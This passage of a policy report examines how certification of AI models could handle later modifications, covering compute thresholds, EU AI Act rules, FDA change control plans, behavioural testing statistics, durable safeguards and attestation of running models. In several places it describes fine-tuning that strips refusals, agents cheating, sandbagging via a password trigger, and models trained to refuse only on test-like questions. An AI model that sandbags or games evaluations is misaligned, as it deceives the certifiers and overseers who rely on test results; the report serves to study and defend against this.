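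The number of parameters stays the same, so it cancels out and the rule compares only training tokens. To exceed the threshold, the software company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion, which would take over 500,000 passes through its clinical notes.

If the original developer had kept its figures secret and the company could not estimate them, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²². This is 63 times lower, but the fine-tuning would still be almost 8,000 times below it.

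Much less training than this can weaken a model's safety. In an experiment described earlier, training on 100 harmless examples undid most of a Llama 3 model's refusals. If each example had 200 tokens, one pass through them would take 8.4 × 10¹⁵ operations on the hospital's model. The threshold is 250 million times higher.

The Commission expects a model to change significantly when it is modified with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. That is plausible, but a model modified with less may also change significantly. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model, and it wanted to treat large and small models equally. This is a sensible way to compare amounts of training, but it doesn't help predict whether the training removed the model's refusals.

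The rule is better suited to finding companies that have in effect built a new model. Few modifications currently meet the criterion, as the Commission acknowledges, so most downstream developers have no reason to evade the rule. The Commission describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

A company that did come close could find ways to stay below the threshold. For models without systemic risk, only computation that directly updates the parameters counts, so the company could use large amounts of uncounted computation to generate better training data. The guidance on modifiers also doesn't specify whether to add up the computation used by several companies that each train the model a little further. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) discusses similar tactics for avoiding the 10²⁵ threshold, such as spreading training across many devices so that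 the total is hard to measure.

### Change of purpose and substantial modification

The EU AI Act uses a different trigger for high-risk systems, called substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the provider made the change, Article 25 makes that party the new provider.

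Article 25 also applies when a new purpose turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company pays for access to a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. Although the company has not altered the chat system, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The hospital's software supplier would probably become one too, and would then need a conformity assessment for its prescribing product, even though its fine-tuning was far below the computation threshold.

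That assessment might not reveal that the model had become more willing to help with weapons. The high-risk requirements cover areas such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and an assessor would apply them to the product's medical purpose. The lost refusals could therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

None of this applies yet. The rules for the listed uses, which include recruitment and education, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, probably including the hospital's, will start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October they had published only one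 of the standards for high-risk systems.

The duty to reassess a modified system therefore has no enforcement record. Slaughter and May, another law firm, notes that high-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company with an exempt system has a reason not to redesign it.

It is also unclear how much a change must affect compliance before it counts as substantial. Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but Schnurr reported in June 2026 that they were still being prepared.

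Schnurr illustrates the uncertainty with a retailer's tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also used it to choose employees for promotion, gave it company data and added video analysis, this would probably be a substantial modification. It is harder to classify smaller steps, such as using the tool for every vacancy, retraining it on recent applications, or replacing the underlying language model with a newer version. Lowering the score applicants need to be shortlisted would change no code or training data but may also alter the risks.

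A purpose trigger works best when someone decides on a new use. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and some HR staff use it to compare job candidates. If the provider later lets the assistant plan and use tools by itself, the assistant might contribute to hiring decisions without anyone having chosen that purpose.

Companies can also adjust how they describe a product. Schnurr notes that providers choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment, and a broad definition means fewer uses count as new. Yew and colleagues suggest that some providers will instead define the purpose narrowly, so that customers with other uses become responsible as new providers. They also expect some companies to market products for schools as general-purpose models that happen to be useful in education. The Commission's draft guidelines may limit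 this last tactic because, according to Slaughter and May, one factor in them is whether a provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A trigger can influence which technique a company uses. Yew and colleagues argue that deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, may choose "prompt-tuning" over fine-tuning. By prompt-tuning they mean steering a model with written prompts. Even if both techniques had the same effect, a deployer could argue that prompts had not changed the system enough to count as a substantial modification. Deployers have a considerable incentive to do this, because making a system comply can cost up to €400,000, according to estimates the paper cites.

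The deployer's argument looks weak under Article 3(23), which covers any unplanned change that affects compliance and does not mention weights. It would be much stronger under a computation threshold, because writing a prompt involves no training. But prompts can matter a great deal, since a single sentence in the instructions made Vaid's agents cheat far more often.

Yew and colleagues mostly predict how companies will behave, and they acknowledge that there was little documented evidence of such tactics under the Act. A shift towards prompting would not always be bad for safety, because a company can withdraw a prompt in seconds and the weights remain the ones the testers examined.

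### When a changed system is legally a new one

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats substantial modification as a question about identity, namely when an updated system stops being the one the provider assessed. Ferrario draws on a philosophical account of artefacts in which an object can remain the same even if its parts change. In Ferrario's version, an AI system remains the same system if it keeps the same function, the same "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements that define correct functioning in its setting) and the same "trustworthiness level" (a score for how well it meets them).

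Ferrario applies this to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model on new data for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

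Ferrario's test supports the clinicians unless the provider specified the changes in advance. The system still sorts patients, but the fairness constraints and explanations alter its profile, and the retraining probably reflects a fall in its level.

The profile is useful because checking accuracy alone would have missed these changes. The level is harder to apply because, read strictly, the test would treat a system as new even if it had only improved. The level also combines many requirements into one figure, and Domingues and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models with identical overall scores can behave quite differently. Ferrario offers the account as a conceptual tool and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

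The provider in the example has licensed the system to twelve institutions, which may no longer all have the same one. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no criterion of its own for when two copies count as the same system. A certification scheme would need such a criterion, because evidence from one hospital's copy may not apply to a copy that other engineers have changed.

### Measured changes in behaviour

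In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose three triggers that depend partly on how a system behaves and have different consequences. They focus mainly on hosted models that providers change without telling customers, a problem they studied by scoring companies' disclosures. They criticise the one-third rule for mainly covering fine-tuning and leaving out many changes to the software around a model.

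| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a dangerous capability that was absent before | Re-evaluate the system in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts that differ from earlier ones by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, filters, tools or computation limit | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

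The component trigger is like an any-change rule, but with a much milder consequence. A provider that corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt would have to record the change but not repeat any tests. The record would also draw attention to changes that might be worth testing, such as the hospital product's new prescribing tool.

Ferrario and Hatherley warn that telling users about every update would overload them. They want users to hear only about changes big enough to affect how much to rely on the system, including some that would not require a new assessment under the AI Act. A regulator could still receive the complete record while doctors receive only the few notices that matter to them.

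Abraham and Bucknall say their numerical thresholds are illustrative, and they do not settle which behaviours to measure. Their scheme also fits hosted models best, because a provider controls what it runs. They leave open-weight models, such as the hospital's, to future work.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

With a behavioural trigger, someone has to test a changed system to find out whether it needs a new certification. Manufacturers face the same problem with the FCC's Class I changes. The cost of testing depends on how small a difference the scheme needs to detect.

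Suppose a certified model fails to refuse 1% of dangerous requests, and the scheme should notice if a modified version fails to refuse 2%. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and aim for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of prompts needed for each version is then approximately:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

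Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% chances. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version. The table lists the results for other pairs of rates.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 42.5% | About 32 |
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
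| 1% | 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The top row matches the clinical assistant in *SafeTune* before and after its medical training. A few dozen prompts would usually have revealed a loss that large. Small losses take many more prompts to find, and they matter most when the original requirement was strict.

A tester who only checks whether the new version exceeds a fixed 1% limit needs fewer prompts, because the uncertainty in the original model's score no longer matters. About 980 prompts would be enough to detect a true rate of 2%.

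These figures assume independent prompts and a judge that makes no mistakes, and they cover only one behaviour. Checking eight behaviours with separate prompts would take about 18,500 prompts per version. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, about a third of unchanged models would fail at least one. Testers could demand stronger evidence before reporting a difference, but would then need even more prompts.

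Running a few thousand prompts may be practical for a chat assistant, since software can send them and another model can judge the answers. Testing agents can take far more tokens. In AISI's simulated network attack, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Running 2,300 attempts of that length would take 69 billion tokens per version, so a certification body would probably have to make fewer attempts and detect only large changes.

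### Preparing for the test

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider might also optimise its model for known reference prompts while the model's behaviour drifts on other prompts. They suggest changing the reference prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, but they expect this only to reduce the problem.

If testers give the new version different prompts from the old one, a difference in scores may come from the prompts. Testers would therefore have to run both versions on the new prompts, and the provider of a hosted model would have to keep the certified version available for comparison.

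Yew and colleagues describe two further tactics that they expect from companies trying to avoid the AI Act's systemic-risk category. A company could choose benchmarks on which its model looks less capable, or train the model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. They cite research in which a password in the prompt controlled how well a fine-tuned model performed on a benchmark. They compare this to the devices that Volkswagen installed to reduce its cars' emissions during tests. A company could similarly train a model to refuse dangerous requests only when they resemble test questions.

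### Six changes to the hospital's product

The table below shows which triggers would respond if the hospital's product were already certified and one of six things then happened.

| Change | Any change | One-third rule | New purpose | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in the system prompt | Yes | No | No | Very unlikely |
| More fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of notes | Yes | No | No | If refusals fall far enough |
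| A token limit 20 times higher | Yes | No | No | If the tests include long tasks |
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Use of the unchanged product to rank emergency patients | No | No | Yes | No |
| New calibration in another system that supplies its data | No | No | No | If the tests use current data |

No column is satisfactory in every row, so a scheme would probably have to combine triggers with different consequences. It could require companies to record every change to a component, as Abraham and Bucknall propose, and to run a short test after fine-tuning or adding a tool. A poor result would lead to a full test. A new purpose would require a new certification regardless of test results, because the original requirements were for different work. The scheme could also exempt changes already planned for in the first assessment, as Article 3(23) does.

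The fewer prompts the short test uses, the larger the loss of safety it could miss. With 200 prompts per version, testers would probably notice a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% but not one from 1% to 2%. If the hospital's model has to refuse 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, 200 prompts are too few, and the software company would need a longer test each time it fine-tuned the model.

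## Changes approved or tested before they are made

A certification body can decide how a change will affect a certificate before the change is made. It can approve planned changes together with the product, or ask for tests of modified versions before release. Medical regulators have developed advance approval furthest and already use it for devices that contain AI.

### The FDA's change control plans

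The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule is awkward for AI devices, because manufacturers want to retrain their models as new patient data arrives. In December 2022, Congress passed into law an alternative that the FDA had suggested in 2019, which lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

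The FCC also clears some changes in advance, but through one rule for all manufacturers. An FDA plan covers a single device, and the manufacturer drafts it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the current version, from August 2025, lists the same three.

The plan first describes the changes. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, or accepting images from more camera models. The manufacturer has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

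A test protocol then sets the acceptance limits in advance and describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Without the comparison to the original, ten updates could each lose one percentage point of accuracy, pass a limit that allows a one-point loss, and leave the device ten points less accurate.

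The last part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the result of making them all.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go straight into use. In a variation, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must apply again before advertising this improvement, because the plan contained no test of predictions.

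If a new version misses an acceptance limit, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer could return devices to an earlier version if an update causes problems later.

The plan also stops covering a listed change if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another FDA example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. It then needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that under the August 2025 guidance, failing to follow a plan can make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", which are legal grounds for enforcement. Most changes to the plan itself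 also need a new submission.

### How manufacturers have used the plans

According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one of these plans. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The new version had to meet the same limits as the original for sensitivity and specificity (how well it identifies people with and without the disease). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The manufacturer also checked that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients.

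Such limits are easier to write for a diagnosis than for free text. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reported in April that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. An FDA discussion paper from 2026 suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified generative devices, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). But the discussion paper does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs if an AI judge chose the update. This matters for language models because AI judges score many of their safety tests.

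Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Its plans have the same three parts, and changes must likewise stay within the original intended use. IMDRF warns that plans make the first application more complex for the manufacturer and the regulator, and that some countries may not accept them.

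### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Changes that a provider planned in the first conformity assessment are not substantial modifications under the AI Act. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the provider must describe these changes in its technical documentation, but that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. If "periodic retraining on new data" were enough detail, a provider could exempt almost any later version of its model. A stricter reading might require the description to include data sources, tests and numerical limits, as an FDA plan does.

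The EU is also considering change control plans for its separate law on medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of new assessments often leads manufacturers to sell a device with a fixed model. Plans would help when a manufacturer can foresee its changes at the time it applies, but developers of innovative AI often cannot.

Even an approved change may cause problems for users. Ferrario and Hatherley note that users learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. A nurse who has learned that one kind of alarm is usually false may keep ignoring it after an update makes it reliable. A plan therefore needs to include what the company will tell users, as the FDA's guidance recommends.

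### Aircraft modified by outside companies

FDA plans cover the manufacturer's own changes. In aviation, companies often modify aircraft they did not design. Williams and colleagues include these modifications among their case studies from other industries.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. If another company wants to make a major change to the design, such as turning a passenger plane into a freighter, it must apply for a supplemental type certificate. Minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, go through a simpler process. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the aircraft needs a new type certificate.

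A supplemental certificate consists of the original type certificate and the FAA's approval of the change. The company must show that the altered aircraft meets the requirements, but it can rely on the original approval for anything the change does not affect. Others can make the same change to more aircraft of that type if the supplemental certificate's holder gives written permission.

An AI certification body could also issue supplemental certificates. The original certificate would still apply to the weights that the hospital software company downloaded, and the company would get a second one for its fine-tuned version and scaffold. Relying on the original certificate would probably save the company less work than it saves an aviation company. Engineers can usually identify which parts of an aircraft a new cargo door affects, but fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour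 on others. The software company would therefore have to repeat most of the behavioural tests, although it could reuse the original test methods and documentation.

Separately approved changes can also interfere with each other. Supplemental certificates typically require the installer to check that the change is compatible with earlier modifications to the same aircraft. A hospital might similarly combine one company's certified fine-tuning with another's certified scaffold, and neither certificate would cover the combination.

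A supplemental certificate covers one change, so a company that retrained its model every quarter would need four a year. It could avoid this by including a change control plan in its first application.

### Proving that a range of weights is safe

Under a change control plan, the manufacturer still has to test every new version. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to make some of this testing unnecessary. The method calculates a region of weights and proves that every model in it has a certain property. A developer could then retrain the model in any way, as long as the new weights stayed inside the region.

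Let *θ* stand for all the model's weights, and let *φ* be a score for how badly the model does on an input *x* with correct answer *y*. The property is that the average score must not exceed a limit *δ*. A region *T* around the current weights is safe if, for every set of weights *θ′* in it:

average of *φ*(*θ′*, *x*, *y*) ≤ *δ*

Finding the largest such region exactly is impractical, so the researchers mostly look for a box, in which each weight has its own minimum and maximum. They calculate the worst result that any combination of weights in the box could produce, then use an optimisation program to enlarge the box while that result stays within the limit. If later training pushes a weight outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

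For example, suppose a toy model multiplies an input of 10 by a single weight between 0.8 and 1.2, so its output is always between 8 and 12. If the requirement is an output above 7, every permitted weight meets it. If a second layer multiplies the result by another weight with the same range, the output could be anywhere from 6.4 to 14.4, so the proof fails unless the ranges shrink.

This problem is much worse in large networks, which have many layers and billions of weights. The calculation also overestimates the possible range of outputs by more as a network gets deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network may have almost no freedom to change.

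Their experiments were small. They trained one simple network to recognise handwritten digits and retrained only the final classifier of a larger image network. They used language models only to convert text into lists of numbers, and left those models' weights unchanged. A single added layer sorted the text, for example into hateful and harmless comments. When the researchers retrained this layer on new datasets, the method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task, though this sometimes reduced accuracy on the new one.

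The method is attractive for certification because an inspector could check whether each weight was in its permitted range without running any tests. But the experiments did not change the weights inside a language model or examine the answers it writes, so it is unknown whether the method could guarantee that a chatbot keeps refusing dangerous requests. A guarantee of average accuracy on familiar kinds of input would also give little assurance about how the model would respond to unusual prompts that an attacker might choose, or behave in a new scaffold.

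The proof also relies on a sample of test inputs. If scores run from 0 to 1, one formula in the paper requires the worst average score in the sample to be below the limit by at least:

√(ln(1/*β*) ÷ 2*N*)

Here *N* is the number of test inputs and *β* is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. Suppose a certification body accepted a 5% chance and required the model to fail on no more than 1% of dangerous requests. By this formula, the body would need about 15,000 test prompts even if no model in the box failed on any of them.

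### Approving a training recipe

A company that retrains often might prefer to have its training process approved instead of each model. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, examine what evidence this approval would require. They define a model recipe as everything that determines the result of training except chance, including the original model, the data, the settings and the software. Running the same recipe again with a new random seed gives a different model.

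Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that reports how often a recipe produces a model that is not good enough. If *S* is a model's test score and *τ* is the minimum acceptable score, the card makes a claim of the form:

probability that *S* < *τ* is at most *ε*

The person or organisation responsible has to choose the minimum score and the tolerable failure rate, *ε*. The card records who chose them and who accepted the risk. It also lists every training run, including those the developer discarded.

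Current documentation rarely contains this information. Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. Only three had documented results from more than one training run, and none had a documented training failure rate. Two models had a note that the published version was the best of three runs, so someone who repeated the training once should expect a worse result on average.

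The researchers also trained models to detect false answers to questions, running each of 36 recipes 59 times. With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97 out of 1, but about one in five fell below the minimum, and several did little better than guessing. The average lay between the two groups, where almost no models scored. Approving this recipe on its average would have meant also accepting the detectors that fell below the minimum.

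It takes many runs to show that failures are rare. If none of *n* runs fails, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *ε* when (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ* is at most 0.05. This takes 29 runs for a failure rate of 10%, 59 runs for 5% and 299 runs for 1%. After five successful runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

The hospital software company could probably manage 59 runs, which together would use about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.004% of the computation that went into the original model. Testing the 59 models would be a bigger burden than the runs themselves.

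A more serious difficulty is that changing the data changes the recipe. In one experiment, a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs after the researchers adapted it to a related task. A card based on last quarter's clinical notes would therefore be only weak evidence about training on the next quarter's notes. The card could help a certification body decide whether a process is reliable enough to include in a change control plan, but the company would still have to test each model before using it.

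### Testing harmful modifications before release

The developer of an open-weight model can't approve each change that other people make, but it can test some of the most dangerous ones before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They gave the biology version access to web browsing and trained the cybersecurity version on hacking exercises. Both performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models at the time, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. The biology version was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to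 release gpt-oss.

This test was much more relevant than checking whether the unmodified model refused dangerous requests, since others could train the refusals away. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most people who might misuse the model. But the result depends on the training methods and tools of mid-2025, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights if better methods appear. The comparison with other open-weight models measures only how much risk the release added, so it would look reassuring even if all of those models were dangerous.

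The tests also covered only two kinds of deliberate misuse, so a hospital could not use OpenAI's results to determine whether fine-tuning on clinical notes had made the model more likely to make mistakes about drug doses. Williams and colleagues doubt that original developers can predict the risks of every modification.

### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers try to build safeguards that are hard to remove by fine-tuning. One approach simulates fine-tuning attacks during the original training and adjusts the model to resist them. Another disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful material so that later training can recover less of it.

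Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested two prominent examples of these defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues likewise conclude that several defences failed against more sophisticated attackers. Certifiers should therefore not call a model "tamper-resistant" without stating which methods the testers tried and how much training they used.

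Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text, 30 times as much as the hospital company's clinical notes. But they could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, so a scaffold with a search tool might supply what the filtering had removed. Filtering also helps little when the danger comes from ordinary medical knowledge that the product needs.

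A certification body could instead require a safety margin, so that the original model exceeds the requirement by enough to absorb later losses. For refusals, the margin would often have to be impossibly large. Behrouzi and colleagues found that attack success rose by 32.3 percentage points in one fine-tuned model. After a rise that large, a model would exceed a 30% limit on attack success even if no attack had succeeded before fine-tuning.

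Margins are more practical for dangerous capabilities, and Davidson and colleagues proposed one called a "safety buffer". Suppose developers expect a dangerous ability to appear in models trained with 10²⁶ operations, and later improvements could improve a model as much as a 20-fold increase in training would. They would then need protective measures for models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations or more. The hospital's model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, would be above that threshold.

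### A change control plan for the hospital's product

Suppose the hospital software company has its own certificate for the fine-tuned model and its scaffold. It wants to retrain the model every quarter on another 10 million tokens of clinical notes, and the certification body agrees to a plan based on the FDA's.

The description of changes would require the original model, training method, tools and token limit to stay the same, and would allow new notes only from the same kinds of department. After each retraining, the certification body would give the model 2,000 dangerous requests that the company has never seen. The required refusal rate is still 99%, but to allow for chance, the new version could go into use only if it refused at least 1,988 of the requests, or 99.4%.

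With this limit, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only about 4% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 79% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% would almost always pass. The company would therefore need a model comfortably better than the requirement, or the plan would often block acceptable updates.

The plan would also have to limit repeated attempts. If the company trained 20 versions with failure rates just above 1% and submitted them all, there would be about an even chance of at least one passing. The certification body could allow two attempts per quarter and require a record of every training run. After a second failure, hospitals would keep the previous version.

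Besides covering refusals, the protocol would need limits for wrong doses, missed allergies and refusals of doctors' legitimate questions, each compared with both the original and the latest version. Testers would have to run these checks in the complete scaffold.

| Change | Would the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining on similar notes | Yes, if the new version passes |
| A separate version for one hospital | Yes, if the plan includes local versions and tests each one |
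| An updated format for patients' records | Yes, within the formats listed in the plan |
| A newer model from the original developer | Probably not, because its behaviour would be too hard to predict |
| Prescriptions sent without a doctor's signature | No, because this removes a safeguard that the approval relied on |
| Ranking emergency patients | No, because this is a new purpose |
| Prompt changes by a hospital | No, unless the plan sets limits for them |

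Urgent repairs need their own entry in the plan. If someone discovers a prompt that gets round the model's refusals, the company may want to tighten its filter the same day. The plan could allow this if a short test shows that the filter blocks the new prompt and still lets through ordinary questions about opioids and overdoses. Otherwise, the company would have to leave the weakness in place until it had a new approval.

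## Checking that the running model is the certified one

A certification can lapse without anyone noticing. If the hospital software company retrains its model outside the agreed plan but keeps the product's name, hospitals will go on relying on the certificate until someone discovers the change.

Even a provider may not know that its own service has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and weeks passed before anyone detected them. A rule that only required companies to report their own changes would not have helped during those weeks.

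How well an outsider can check depends on whether they have the model's file, a report from the server's hardware, or only the answers.

### Hashes and signatures

Anyone who has a model's file can compare its hash, the short identifying code discussed earlier, with the one the certification body recorded during testing. The hospital's model has 70 billion parameters, which fill about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an ordinary server can hash a file of that size in minutes.

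A hash function mixes its input so thoroughly that any change to a file changes its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits, and altering a single digit of the file changes about half of them. About half also change if a company adjusts one weight by a millionth or replaces the whole model, so comparing hashes doesn't show how large a change was. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) repeats an old warning from computer security that a program's hash identifies the program but guarantees nothing about what it does.

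A hash of the weights does not detect changes to the rest of the configuration, so a certification body could record a separate hash for each part, including the system prompt, filter and tool definitions. A mismatch would show which part had changed, and the hospital could check whether the change control plan allows changes to that part.

The person checking also needs to know that the recorded hash is genuine. A digital signature helps because it lets anyone confirm that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that includes a hash of the test evidence, an expiry date and a revocation status, so that software could check it automatically.

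Signatures fail if someone steals the key, or if the key's owner signs an unsafe model. They also have no effect on a computer that will run unsigned files.

A customer using a hosted model has no file to check. The provider could sign a statement with each answer, but a signature doesn't make the statement true. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed answers, acknowledges that its signatures would not prove which weights produced an answer or that the provider had added no hidden prompt. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

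### Reports from the server's hardware

Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the provider. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the server's operating system cannot read or alter. The hardware hashes the program as it loads and signs a report containing the hash with that chip's key. The customer's software checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and connects only if they match. The customer now has to trust the chip manufacturer and whoever supplied the expected hash.

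Large companies already use attestation to protect privacy. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a system for running AI features on private messages. Before a phone sends anything, it checks that a third party, Cloudflare, has logged the hashes of the server's software, model weights and system prompts. Approvals last for weeks for the base software and months for models. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn items every three hours.

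A certification body could run a similar log. It would add the hashes of each configuration it had certified, and customers' software would refuse to connect to any other. In Meta's system, however, Meta decides which models to log. Meta lets researchers inspect the programs but keeps the weights and system prompts private, so outsiders can tell from the log that a model is new but not whether it is safer.

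Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a comparable system, which Apple extended to Google's data centres in 2026. For components that could leak users' data, the system's attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who compromised one vendor's technology would still have to compromise the other's.

Attestation is easy to get wrong. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system and found 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one case, the server read configuration files after the hardware had computed the hash, so an insider could have used those files to load malicious code and the attestation report would still have looked valid. In another, nothing in the report tied it to the current connection, so an attacker who broke into one server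 once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems before launch. An AI product could have the first problem if it loaded its system prompt after the hardware had computed the hash.

Physical attacks are harder to rule out. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, someone could run an AI model outside the protected area and still produce convincing reports. The attack requires physical access to the server. An AI provider with its own data centre has that access, and the provider is the company that a certification scheme needs to check. The requirement may be more reassuring when the concern is a remote hacker.

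Even a genuine report shows only that the server loaded something with a certain hash. Imamura proposes a way to link that hash to test results while keeping the file private. A publicly inspectable test program would run inside a TEE, read the file, and sign a statement containing the file's hash and the results. A hospital could then check that the server was running the same file that passed. The design allows the file to contain model weights, but Imamura's prototype only scanned Python code for security flaws. A developer could still run many tests and publish only the good results, so Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the results specify the tests.

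### Mathematical proofs of computation

Song's system is meant to work without users having to trust either the provider or a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights, hidden prompts and settings without revealing them. It then produces a mathematical proof for an answer, and anyone can check that proof against the commitment.

Proving every calculation would be very expensive, so the proof covers a random sample. If a share *σ* of the computation is wrong and the proof checks *k* random pieces, the chance of catching at least one wrong piece is:

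1 − (1 − *σ*)*ᵏ*

Ten checks would catch a provider that faked half of the computation 99.9% of the time, but only 65% of the time if it faked a tenth. The system makes 315 checks by default, because a dishonest provider could keep trying until the sample happened to miss the faked parts. Even with 315 checks, the guarantee covers only cheating on at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens. Extending it to cheating on at least a tenth takes 2,073 checks.

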